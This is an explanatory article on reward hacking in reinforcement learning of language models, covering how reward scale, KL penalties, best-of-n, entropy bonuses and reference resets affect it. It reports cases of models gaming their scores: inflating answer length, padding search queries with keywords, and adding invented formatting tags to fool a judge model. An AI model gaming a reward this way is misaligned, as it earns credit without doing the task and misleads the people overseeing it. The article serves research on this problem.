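# Does a Stronger Reward Signal Make Reward Hacking More or Less Likely?

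## What is reward hacking, and what does reward size mean?

Reward hacking is a failure in which a machine learning system raises the score it is trained on without doing the task that the score stands for. It arises in reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) for each, and shifts toward the actions that earned more. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic case from a boat-racing video game. The designers rewarded an agent for collecting items and for winning, but it never finished the race and instead circled a small area, picking up the same items over and over.

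Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning to make a model's answers more helpful, accurate or safe. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so training maximizes a stand-in, called the proxy reward. The quality the designers actually want is called the true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) defines reward hacking as optimization that moves probability toward outputs with a high proxy reward while degrading the true reward. People also use the term for many milder cases, in which the proxy reward rises but the true reward stays the same.

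Padding is the most common form of reward hacking in language models, according to Wang and colleagues. Human raters tend to prefer longer answers, so a scoring model trained on their choices learns to score longer answers higher, and the language model then learns to write them. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning increased the average answer of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1,171 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 2,343 on a benchmark of chat quality. The extra length was mostly unnecessary, since a training method that took length into account raised the model's benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers of 1,178 tokens.

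A model can also raise its reward by hedging. *CoRe* (2026) describes a language model that rewrote users' queries for a video search engine. Its reward rose when the rewritten query matched the videos users had clicked better than it matched the ones they had ignored. The model learned to append clauses naming several things the user might have meant. The program that scored relevance had a mild bias toward shared words, and clicked videos tended to cover more topics than ignored ones, so the extra keywords raised the clicked videos' scores more. The program also processed each query only up to a length limit, so text past the limit did not lower the reward. The developers added one penalty for length and another for reaching the limit.

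### The training loop

The model in training is the policy. For each prompt it defines a probability distribution over possible responses. One round of training samples some responses, scores them, and compares each score with a baseline, often the average score for that prompt. The difference is the response's advantage. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. In symbols, the update is an average over the sampled responses of

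advantage × ∇ log π(response),

where π(response) is the probability that the policy gives to the response, and the second factor is the direction in parameter space that raises it. The advantage supplies the sign and the size of the push.

Suppose three responses score 2, 3 and 7. The average is 4, and subtracting it from each score gives advantages of −2, −1 and +3. Adding 100 points to every score would leave the advantages unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows that subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the response leaves the expected update unchanged and can make updates less noisy.

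With nothing to hold it back, this loop follows the scores wherever they lead. The usual restraint is a charge for moving away from the reference policy, the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Training then maximizes

average proxy reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(response) / π_ref(response)) over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows quickly when the policy favors responses that the reference policy rarely gave. A response that goes from a probability of 1% to 50% contributes 0.5 × log 50, or about 2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The coefficient β is the amount the penalty subtracts from the reward for each nat of divergence. The effect of reward size therefore depends on the scale of the reward relative to β. The ratio of the two is one way to express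 optimization pressure, meaning how hard training pushes the policy toward high proxy reward. The penalty is optional, and Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models have switched it off.

### Where the scores come from

Some proxies are mechanical checks, such as unit tests for code or a comparison with the known answer to a math problem. Others are reward models, networks that read a prompt and a response and output a number. To train one, developers usually show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. Turning those choices into numbers takes a statistical assumption, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model:

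P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give even odds. A gap of 1 means people prefer the higher-scored response about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. Training fits the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as "logistic regression on reward differences".

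The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Adding 50 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves each predicted preference unchanged. The constant can vary by prompt, so a 4 on one prompt doesn't necessarily mean better work than a 2 on another. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that scores are comparable only between items that the training comparisons connect. If people compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data provide no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's.

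The gaps between rewards are only slightly better justified than the zero point. A single choice shows which option a person prefers, but not by how much. The size of the gap is inferred from how consistently people choose one option over the other, using an assumed sigmoid relationship between the two. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry as a special case of a broader model and shows that this case holds only under particular assumptions about how the underlying quality scores are distributed.

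Other assumptions give different reward gaps. If people agree on three pairs of responses 73.1%, 95.3% and 99.75% of the time, the sigmoid gives gaps of 1, 3 and 6. The cumulative normal curve, a reasonable alternative, gives gaps of 1, about 2.7 and about 4.6 when scaled so that the smallest is again 1. The two models differ most where people are nearly unanimous, which is also where the data are weakest, since it takes thousands of comparisons to tell 99.75% agreement from 99.9%.

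Labels with no noise do not fix the size of the gaps between scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) encountered a version of this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid the cost of human labels, they used a large "gold" reward model to stand in for the true reward and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. The response with the higher gold score was always labeled as better, however close the two scores were. A proxy that already ranks the responses correctly can keep improving its fit to such labels by widening the gaps indefinitely. Gao and colleagues rescaled the proxy scores afterwards, using a separate set of labels that did reflect the gold model's confidence.

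A good fit also doesn't show that the scores measure quality. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that raters' consistent preference for familiar formats or concise answers fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, even though it reflects habit rather than considered judgment. The reward model also extrapolates when it scores responses unlike any that people compared, and reinforcement learning tends to move the policy toward such responses.

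### PPO, GRPO and best-of-n

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, the method behind most early work on language models. PPO trains a second network to predict future reward and uses the prediction as the baseline. It takes several update steps on each batch of samples. To keep those steps from going too far, it clips the ratio between a response's new and old probability, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 (for language models, the ratio applies to each token). Past that range, moving further in the rewarded direction doesn't improve the training objective. The reward itself is not clipped. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, the average score was 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no restraint on the updates.

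GRPO does without the second network. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and computes each advantage from the group itself. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the formula as

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

This operation is called group normalization. Yang and colleagues report that GRPO and similar methods have become the default for language models, largely because sampling many responses to a prompt is easy and a second full-sized network takes a lot of memory.

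Best-of-n involves no training. It draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The result is still a probability distribution over responses, so it has a divergence from the reference policy, and when no two responses tie the value is exact:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive the divergence, let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that score below a given one. For a response drawn from the reference policy, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by n × u^(n−1), as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves in a more general form. The divergence is the average logarithm of that factor under best-of-n, log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is about 0.64 nats for the best of 4, 6 for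 the best of 1,000, and 10 for the best of 60,000, the largest n that Gao and colleagues tried.

Ties make the true figure smaller, so *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) treats log n − (n − 1)/n as an upper bound, which can be loose when a policy has only a few possible responses. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves another bound, the average of log((1 − (1 − p)^n) / p), where p is the reference probability of the winning response. When p is 0.001, this logarithm never exceeds log 1,000, or about 6.9, while log n − (n − 1)/n grows without limit as n increases.

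The best-of-n formula does not include the reward, because the method uses only the order of the scores. The size of the winning margin has no effect. A reward used this way is an ordinal signal. In a cardinal signal, the numerical differences affect the update, as they do in PPO. GRPO is also cardinal, but less completely, because it discards the group's average and overall spread and keeps only the relative sizes of the gaps. Designers clip a reward by cutting it off at a fixed upper limit, lower limit or both. With an upper limit of 2, a score of 3 becomes 2 and a score of 1 stays the same.

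### Four things a stronger reward can mean

To distinguish the meanings, suppose a policy can give three answers to a prompt: a poor one, a good one, and one that exploits a flaw in the reward model, such as a long, confident answer with nothing correct in it.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.39 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploiting | 0.01 | 3 | 0 |

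The reward model scores the first two answers correctly but scores the third far too high. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, its scores imply that people would choose the exploiting answer over the good one 88% of the time, compared with 27% under the true rewards. Before training, this error hardly matters because the exploit is so rare. The average proxy reward is 0.42, close to the average true reward of 0.39.

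One way to strengthen this reward is to increase its overall scale. Multiplying every reward by ten makes the proxy rewards 0, 10 and 30. The order stays the same, and the gap between the exploit and the good answer is still twice the gap between the good answer and the poor one. Whether this changes the final policy depends on the algorithm and on β.

The spread of scores within the compared group depends on which responses happen to be sampled, even when the scale of the reward stays the same. In a group of poor and good answers, the scores are 1 point apart. If a group contains both a poor answer and an exploiting one, the spread is 3 points. If every answer is good, there is no spread, so no response has an advantage.

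"Stronger" can also refer to how far the highest-scoring responses stand above the rest. Squaring the proxy rewards gives 0, 1 and 9, which raises the top score and leaves the scores of the poor and good answers unchanged. Two reward models can score nearly every ordinary answer the same and still give very different scores to the highest-scoring one in ten thousand. A high top score isn't necessarily a defect, since an outstanding honest answer may deserve it.

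Finally, reward size can mean the payoff of the exploit relative to honest success. In the table, the exploit earns 2 points more than the good answer. This relative payoff can grow while the maximum score stays the same. For example, a programming task might award 1 point for passing every test, while a trick that used to earn half a point now earns the full point. The maximum is still 1, but cheating now earns as much as honest work. The relative payoff can also shrink while the rewards get bigger. If the designers raised the proxy reward for the good answer from 1 to 5, the scores would have a wider range and a higher maximum, but the exploit would earn 2 points less than the good answer.

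## Does multiplying every reward by a constant change the outcome?

Multiplying every reward by a constant changes the outcome if training includes a KL penalty, because it changes the size of the reward relative to the penalty. Without a penalty, a positive constant leaves the best policy the same and can affect only how training approaches it. Both results follow mathematically from the training objective.

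### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, with r(y) as the proxy reward of response y, the penalized objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

Both sums run over the same responses with the same weights, so they combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) ].

The denominator, π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), is positive for every response that the reference policy can give, but it doesn't sum to 1. Dividing it by its sum, Z, turns it into a probability distribution:

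π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

In terms of π*, the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π* is the unique best policy. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves the result this way, and Fan (2026) derives the same formula with calculus in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*.

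The operation is called exponential tilting, and it is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) identifies π* with the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, in which β would be a temperature. Many papers attach the coefficient to the reward instead, so their β is 1/β here.

The formula is easiest to use as a statement about odds. For any two responses a and b,

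π*(a) / π*(b) = π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β).

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy, because the constant cancels out of the difference r(a) − r(b). *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) proves that this holds for a wide family of penalties besides KL, even if the constant varies by prompt. Multiplying every reward by c changes the exponent to c(r(a) − r(b))/β, which has the same effect as dividing β by c. Multiplying the rewards by ten therefore makes the penalty a tenth as strong relative to the rewards, unless the developer also multiplies β by ten, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

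For a reward model trained on human comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, exp(r(a) − r(b)) is the odds that a person prefers a to b. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) point out in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* that tilting therefore multiplies the reference policy by human preferences raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1 the policy uses the preference odds unchanged. At β = 0.1 it raises them to the tenth power, so a 73% preference becomes odds of about 22,000 to 1.

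### The three-response example

The earlier example had a poor answer, a good one and an exploiting one, with reference probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3. Only the good answer has any true reward, so its probability is also the average true reward. At c/β = 1, the three terms before normalization are 0.60, 0.39 × e ≈ 1.06, and 0.01 × e³ ≈ 0.20. They sum to 1.86, which gives the good answer 57% and the exploit 11%. Other scales work the same way:

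| c/β | Poor | Good | Exploiting | Average proxy reward (before scaling) | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.42 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 47% | 50% | 3.5% | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 32% | 57% | 11% | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 8% | 38% | 54% | 1.99 | 1.97 |
| 4 | under 0.1% | 1% | 99% | 2.97 | 4.48 |

The proxy reward rises with each row of the table, while true quality rises and then falls. At c/β = 2, the policy is slightly worse than it was before training. Multiplying the rewards by c didn't change the ranking of the scores or the relative sizes of the reward model's errors. The exploit started out 39 times rarer than the good answer, but its reward is 2 points higher, which multiplies its odds against the good answer by exp(2c/β). That factor passes 39 when c/β reaches about 1.83, and the policy then produces the exploit more often than the good answer.

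The average true reward peaks earlier, at c/β ≈ 1.13, where the good answer has a probability of 57.4%. Under exponential tilting, the average true reward changes with c/β at a rate equal to the covariance between true reward and proxy reward under the current policy. In the example, this covariance equals the good answer's probability times (1 − average proxy reward), so it is zero when the average proxy reward reaches 1, the good answer's own score. Beyond that point, the exploit raises the average above the good answer's score, and increasing c/β further makes the good answer rarer.

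The same reasoning applies to any trait of a response. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that the change in a trait's frequency equals the covariance, under the reference policy, between the trait and exp(r/β), divided by Z. A trait such as agreeing with the user's mistakes therefore becomes more common if the responses that show it have a higher average exp(r/β) than those that don't. When the reward scale is small, this is close to comparing average rewards. At a large scale, a few very high rewards dominate the comparison, so a trait that usually lowers the reward can still become more common.

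Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list three possible patterns besides rising and then falling: steady improvement, steady decline, and a decline followed by a recovery. They also state a theorem that, for a class of methods including exponential tilting, the average true reward has at most one turning point, whatever the true reward is. This is too strong, as we can see by adding to the example an excellent answer with a reference probability of one in a million, a proxy reward of 5 and a true reward of 1. The average true reward then rises to 57%, falls to about 11% near c/β = 3.2, and passes 90% by c/β = 6. For exponential tilting, the claim holds if true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, which is probably the case people usually have in mind.

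Soft best-of-n shows the effect of scale without any training. It draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/β), whereas ordinary best-of-n always picks the one with the highest score. Jiao and colleagues show that, for bounded rewards, its output approaches π* with the same β as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues tested it on 60,000 responses by a small model to one summarization prompt. They made the proxy agree with the true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where true reward fell as the proxy rose. With the top 5% reversed, the best finite scale beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% in true reward, starting at around 50 samples. Ordinary best-of-n is the limit of an infinite scale, so a smaller reward helped in this test. But finding the right scale required access to the true reward, which designers mostly lack.

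### Without a penalty

If β is zero, multiplying every reward by c multiplies every policy's average reward by c, so the policy with the highest average stays the same. In the example, that policy always gives the exploit, whether the exploit earns 3 points or 0.003. The tilted policy approaches the same policy as the scale grows. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that an infinite tilt amounts to plain reward maximization among the responses that the reference policy can give.

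Shrinking the reward offers no lasting protection against reward hacking in a run without a penalty. It can delay the exploit because the gradient shrinks by the same factor, which with the simplest optimizer has the same effect as lowering the learning rate. Gradient noise and more elaborate optimizers can change this effect. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the constant.

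Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the KL penalty, while those of Kimi K2 kept it. Their own experiments suggest that dropping it is safe when the proxy reward is hard to fool. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school math problems. When a program checked the answers, accuracy was 72.9% without the penalty and 72.4% with it. When a small language model judged the answers instead, accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% without the penalty, but rose to 55.5% with it. In a similar run with a smaller model, the policy learned to get higher scores from the judge by adding surplus brackets and invented formatting tags.

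### With an entropy bonus

Some algorithms reward randomness instead of penalizing distance from a reference policy. They maximize

average proxy reward + α × H(π), where H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y).

H is the policy's entropy, which is highest when every response is equally likely. The derivation is the same as before but without the reference probabilities, so the best policy is proportional to exp(r(y)/α). Multiplying the reward by c gives the same best policy as dividing α by c.

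In 2018, Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues introduced soft actor-critic, an algorithm used in robot control that maximizes reward plus entropy. The original version had no separate entropy coefficient, so users balanced the two by scaling the reward for each task. If the scale was too small, the policy stayed close to random, and if it was too large, the policy became nearly deterministic before it had explored enough. A later version that year adjusted the entropy coefficient automatically.

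The missing reference probabilities matter a great deal for reward hacking, because the exploit's rarity held it back in the three-response example. With an entropy bonus, the best policy gives the exploit 63% at c/α = 0.5, 84% at 1 and 98% at 2. The good answer's probability starts at one third when c/α = 0 and falls from there, so no scale makes it more likely than picking among the three answers at random. The problem is worse for real language models, since almost every possible string of words is nonsense and entropy favors all strings equally.

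Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, compared a KL penalty with an entropy bonus on summarizing Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. A language model judged how often the trained model's summaries beat the reference summaries. With a KL penalty, training worked at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. With an entropy bonus at the same rate, the 1B and 6.9B models quickly overoptimized regardless of the entropy coefficient. Even at rates ten and twenty times lower, the 2.8B model overoptimized in every run and never beat its starting point. The 1B model trained stably at the lowest rate tested for it, but it did about as well at that rate without the bonus, so the bonus didn't explain its stability.

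The coefficients ranged from 0.01 to 0.5, which is equivalent to changing the reward scale fiftyfold relative to entropy. None of them fixed the failing runs. Çağatan and Akgün attribute this to the direction in which the KL penalty and the entropy bonus push the policy. The KL penalty grows as the policy drifts from the reference, which pushes it back. The entropy bonus is larger for less likely responses, so it has no such restoring force. Reversing the sign of the bonus prevented overoptimization in the 1B model at the higher learning rate but didn't fix the 2.8B model. Each setting had only one run, but luck is unlikely to explain why all the 2.8B runs failed. Çağatan and Akgün also divided the entropy term by response length to stop the models from padding their answers, so the objective wasn't exactly the one in the formula.

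### Reference resets

If scale and β really are interchangeable, two training procedures with the same c/β should end up in the same place. Reference resets offer a test. Every few hundred steps, the developers replace the reference policy with the current policy and carry on with the same β. If each round reaches its optimum, the second round tilts a policy that is already tilted, and after k rounds

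π_k(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(k × r(y)/β).

This is the best policy for a penalty of β/k, or for rewards k times as large. With β = 2 in the three-response example, the probability of the good answer would be 50% after one round, 57% after two and 38% after four.

By this reasoning, resets should eventually make hacking worse. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw that conclusion for image generators in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*. Two existing methods with moving references hacked their rewards so badly that they reported results for those methods from early in training, before the worst of the hacking. Their own method keeps a moving reference but adds a second penalty for moving away from the original model.

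Ackermann and colleagues, by contrast, found that periodically resetting the reference model gave a much higher true reward than keeping it fixed. They used a large "gold" reward model as the true reward for summarization and trained a 1B Pythia model in two ways: with β = 0.06 and a fixed reference, and with β = 0.3 and a reference reset every 200 steps. Five rounds at 0.3 have the same theoretical optimum as one long run at 0.06. After 1,200 steps the two runs had similar proxy rewards, as the formula predicts, despite the gap in gold reward.

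No constant β tested did as well as the resets. Keeping the original reference model and lowering the penalty to β/k in round k gives the same theoretical optimum as resetting in every round. This beat a constant β but still did worse than resets. In the full comparison, resets raised the share of summaries that the gold model rated above the reference summaries from 62% to 78% for the 1B Pythia model, from 69% to 76% for the 2.8B Pythia model, and from 54% to 70% for a 0.5B Qwen model. A 1.5B Qwen model did not improve (82.5% without resets, 82.0% with them).

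Their explanation is that the path of training matters. Late in each round, after the reward has leveled off, the gradient shrinks and the policy settles into a flatter region, where small changes to its parameters reduce the reward only slightly. They measured the reward model's error on the policy's current responses and found that it fell at the same time, so the next round starts where the proxy is more accurate. The supporting theory assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, which is very different from generating text, so the measurements are the main evidence. The advantage also shrank on a second task, following general instructions, where resets beat a tuned KL penalty for a 0.5B model (17.4% against 16.9%) but lost to it for a 3B model (49.2% against 52.8%). These results are too mixed to treat resets as a general remedy, but the summarization runs are enough to show that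 c/β alone doesn't determine the outcome of actual training.

### What the formula leaves out

Two policies can earn the same proxy reward in different ways. At c/β = 1, the tilted policy in the example has an average proxy reward of 0.89 and a true reward of 0.57. A policy that gives the good answer 89% of the time, the poor answer 11% and the exploit never would have the same proxy reward and a true reward of 0.89, but it would be 0.55 nats from the reference policy instead of 0.27. The penalized objective is therefore higher for the worse policy, because making a rare exploit somewhat more common raises the proxy reward with less divergence from the reference policy. As a result, a training run that falls short of the optimum can end with a higher true reward than one that reaches it.

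Most runs probably end far from the policy that maximizes the penalized objective. Çağatan and Akgün used β = 0.05 after dividing the rewards by their running standard deviation, so under the optimal policy each additional standard deviation of reward multiplies a response's odds by e²⁰, or about 500 million. If the reference policy's scores followed a normal distribution, the optimal policy's mean score would be 20 standard deviations higher, at a KL divergence of 200 nats from the reference. Choosing the best of 60,000 samples gives a divergence of only 10 nats. One pass over a set of Reddit posts is very unlikely to get close to 200, and Fan notes that the usual algorithms only approximate the penalized objective. With β this small, the learning rate and the stopping point do much to limit how far the policy moves, a role the formula gives to the penalty.

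The formula also treats each response's probability as if it could be adjusted independently. A neural network computes all of these probabilities from shared parameters, so reinforcing one long answer makes other long answers more likely too, including some that the reward model never scored.

The formula boosts every response according to its reward, however rare the response is, but training can reinforce only the responses it samples. A response with a probability of one in a million has less than a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 draws. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this limits teaching a model new skills, and it applies equally to exploits. In the four-response example, a large enough reward should in theory make the policy favor the excellent answer over the exploit. A real run would usually find the exploit, which appears once in a hundred samples, and could keep producing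 it without ever sampling anything better.

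## How does reward size affect the speed and noise of learning?

With plain gradient descent, multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by that constant. The updates get larger, but they don't point in the right direction any more reliably. Common optimizers also cancel much of the change. Learning speed depends more on the gaps between scores for responses to the same prompt. Training is slow when the reward model scores those responses almost equally, even if it ranks them perfectly.

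### The policy gradient under scaling

Training estimates the policy gradient from N sampled responses:

ĝ = (1/N) Σ A(yᵢ) ∇ log π(yᵢ), where A(yᵢ) = r(yᵢ) − baseline.

Multiplying every reward by c also multiplies a baseline that tracks the average reward, and every advantage, by c. The gradient estimate ĝ becomes cĝ. Its mean and standard deviation grow by a factor of c and its variance by c², so the signal-to-noise ratio (the mean divided by the standard deviation) stays the same. Plain gradient ascent adds ηĝ to the parameters, where η is the learning rate, so scaling the rewards by c has the same effect as multiplying η by c. The gradient of a KL penalty does not grow with the rewards, so the balance between reward and penalty still depends on c/β, where β is the penalty's coefficient.

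The three-response example shows that increasing the reward scale does not improve the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number, a logit, for each response, and each probability is proportional to exp(logit). The expected gradient for a logit is then the response's probability times its advantage. The average proxy reward is 0.42, so the expected gradient is 0.39 × 0.58 ≈ 0.23 for the good answer and 0.01 × 2.58 ≈ 0.03 for the exploit. With a single sampled response, the standard deviations of these gradients are about 0.15 and 0.25, which gives signal-to-noise ratios of 1.5 and 0.1. Multiplying the rewards by ten multiplies the expected gradients and their standard deviations by ten, so both ratios stay the same. Averaging over 100 samples raises both ratios by a factor of ten. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning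 with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proposes setting the learning rate from the signal-to-noise ratio, so that noisier gradients produce smaller steps.

### Adam and gradient clipping

Most language model training uses Adam, an optimizer that Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014). For each parameter, it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and it changes the parameter by

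η × m / (√v + ε).

Multiplying the gradient by c multiplies both m and √v by c, so c cancels. The constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero and matters only when gradients are tiny. *Unit Scaling* (2023) states that the update is unchanged if ε is zero and c stays constant throughout training.

Discovering a high-reward exploit could cause a sudden change in scale, which would violate the second condition. Suppose a steady gradient becomes ten times larger. With the usual decay rates of 0.9 for m and 0.999 for v, m adjusts much faster than v. Adam's step reaches about five times its normal size within 20 updates and is still 25% too large after 1,000. Equal decay rates would prevent the overshoot. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar explanation for why equal rates produce smaller steps in PPO when gradients are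 growing.

Adam also can't correct the balance within a batch, because it rescales the gradient only after averaging. If a developer multiplies the rewards by ten for coding prompts but not for math prompts, coding will dominate the average. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) shows the same problem in forecasting, where data sources with larger numbers had more influence on training under Adam, as they did under plain gradient descent. The KL penalty is part of the same sum, so Adam doesn't undo a change in c/β either.

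Many training runs also clip the gradient's norm, which shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit to that limit. If the limit is 1 and two gradients have lengths 0.5 and 2, clipping leaves the first unchanged and cuts the second to 1. If the rewards are ten times larger, the lengths are 5 and 20, and clipping cuts both to 1. Increasing the rewards further has no effect. But a batch with a weak signal now moves the policy as far as a batch with a strong one, so clipping loses some information about the signal's strength.

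### Critics and large rewards

PPO's baseline comes from the critic, which learns by minimizing the squared error (G − V)², where G is the reward received and V is the critic's prediction. Multiplying both rewards and predictions by c multiplies this loss by c² but the policy's objective only by c. Making both ten times larger, for example, makes the loss a hundred times larger and the objective only ten times larger. When the policy and the critic share a network, the critic's gradient can then outweigh the policy's in updates to the shared weights.

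Reward scale can still affect the noise through the critic. Adam helps less here because the critic has to output larger numbers when rewards are larger. *VectorAdam for Rotation Equivariant Geometry Optimization* (2022) explains that Adam's steps are roughly bounded by the learning rate. Raising a prediction from 0 to 1,000 therefore takes longer than raising it from 0 to 1. Until the critic's predictions become accurate, the baseline is poor and the policy gradient is noisier. In the three-response example, a baseline of 0 instead of 0.42 cuts the good answer's signal-to-noise ratio from about 1.5 to 0.7.

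Sensitivity to reward scale was a known problem in reinforcement learning well before language models. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, tested reward scales on DDPG, an algorithm for robot control that improves its policy by following the critic's gradient. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, DDPG failed to learn when they multiplied the rewards by less than 0.01. Scales of 1 or 10 often worked well, although several earlier papers had used 0.1. The effects were inconsistent across tasks and changed when the network normalized its activations. They recommended tuning the reward scale whenever DDPG is used as a comparison.

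The right scale can also drift during training. *Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) found that critic losses could differ by ten orders of magnitude between Atari games, and could rise or fall substantially during training on one game. It divided the critic's errors by an estimate of their typical size. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) had instead normalized the critic's targets, adjusting the output layer each time so that the predictions stayed the same. Methods without a critic can have the same problem. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) tried random changes to a policy's parameters and moved toward the ones that earned more, dividing each step by the standard deviation of the rewards. Without that division, the steps on a simulated humanoid would have been a thousand times larger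 at iteration 300 than at the start, because the rewards became so variable.

All of these experiments measured success by the task's own reward, so they are evidence about speed and stability but not about hacking. Much of current language model training uses GRPO, which has no critic and so avoids this difficulty. Bounding the rewards is another remedy for methods that use a critic, but it also changes the task.

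### When a reward model barely separates responses

Suppose a reward model gives three responses 0.499, 0.500 and 0.501. The ranking may be perfect, but every advantage is close to zero. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a limit on the gradient for a single prompt:

gradient norm ≤ 6 × L × J × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3).

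L is the maximum response length, and J measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to changes in its parameters. The standard deviation is taken over the current policy's responses, so the gradient vanishes when all the responses score about the same, whether excellent or terrible. In three of seven text-generation datasets, many prompts had low average rewards with almost no spread. Raising the learning rate did not fix this adequately. Training briefly on example answers first worked better, and for some datasets, examples for 1% of the prompts were enough to reach 96% of the reward achieved with examples for all of them.

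Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, extended this from a single gradient to the course of training. Let S be the average, over the training prompts, of the variance of the proxy reward among the initial policy's responses. The time t needed to raise the average reward on any prompt by a fixed amount satisfies

t ≥ K / S^(1/3).

K depends on the size of the desired increase, the KL coefficient, the maximum response length and J. Time means the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, in the limit of small steps and exact gradients. The bound applies to any reward, including the proxy and the true reward, so all of them rise slowly when S is small. The proof shows that the higher derivatives of the objective vanish along with the gradient, so the objective is flat around the starting point and the policy can't quickly reach a steeper region.

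A thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times longer. The actual slowdown can be much larger. For example, dividing all rewards by 1,000 with no KL penalty makes training exactly 1,000 times slower, but it divides the variance by a million, so the theorem guarantees only a 100-fold slowdown.

The bound doesn't include accuracy, the share of response pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. A second theorem shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can improve the true reward arbitrarily slowly. It also shows that a policy can quickly learn a good response from a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly but scores that response far above all others. For best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

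### The experiments on reward variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, Pythia-2.8B, on example answers and then trained it with several reward models in turn. A strong public reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward. The researchers trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. They made a sixth by shrinking ArmoRM's rewards by a factor of 1,000 on half the prompts, so it ranked every pair correctly but had low variance.

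Before training, they rescaled each reward model's scores to have a standard deviation of 1 across all prompts and responses combined. The reward variance they report is therefore the share of the total variance that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which the baseline removes. The reported share ranged from 0.31 to 0.63 for the five learned proxies, and was 0.26 for ArmoRM and 0.11 for its altered version.

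After half a pass over the training prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in proxy reward and 0.83 with the gain in true reward. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward was −0.40. The altered ArmoRM did much worse than the less accurate proxies. For about the first full pass, training on a learned proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself.

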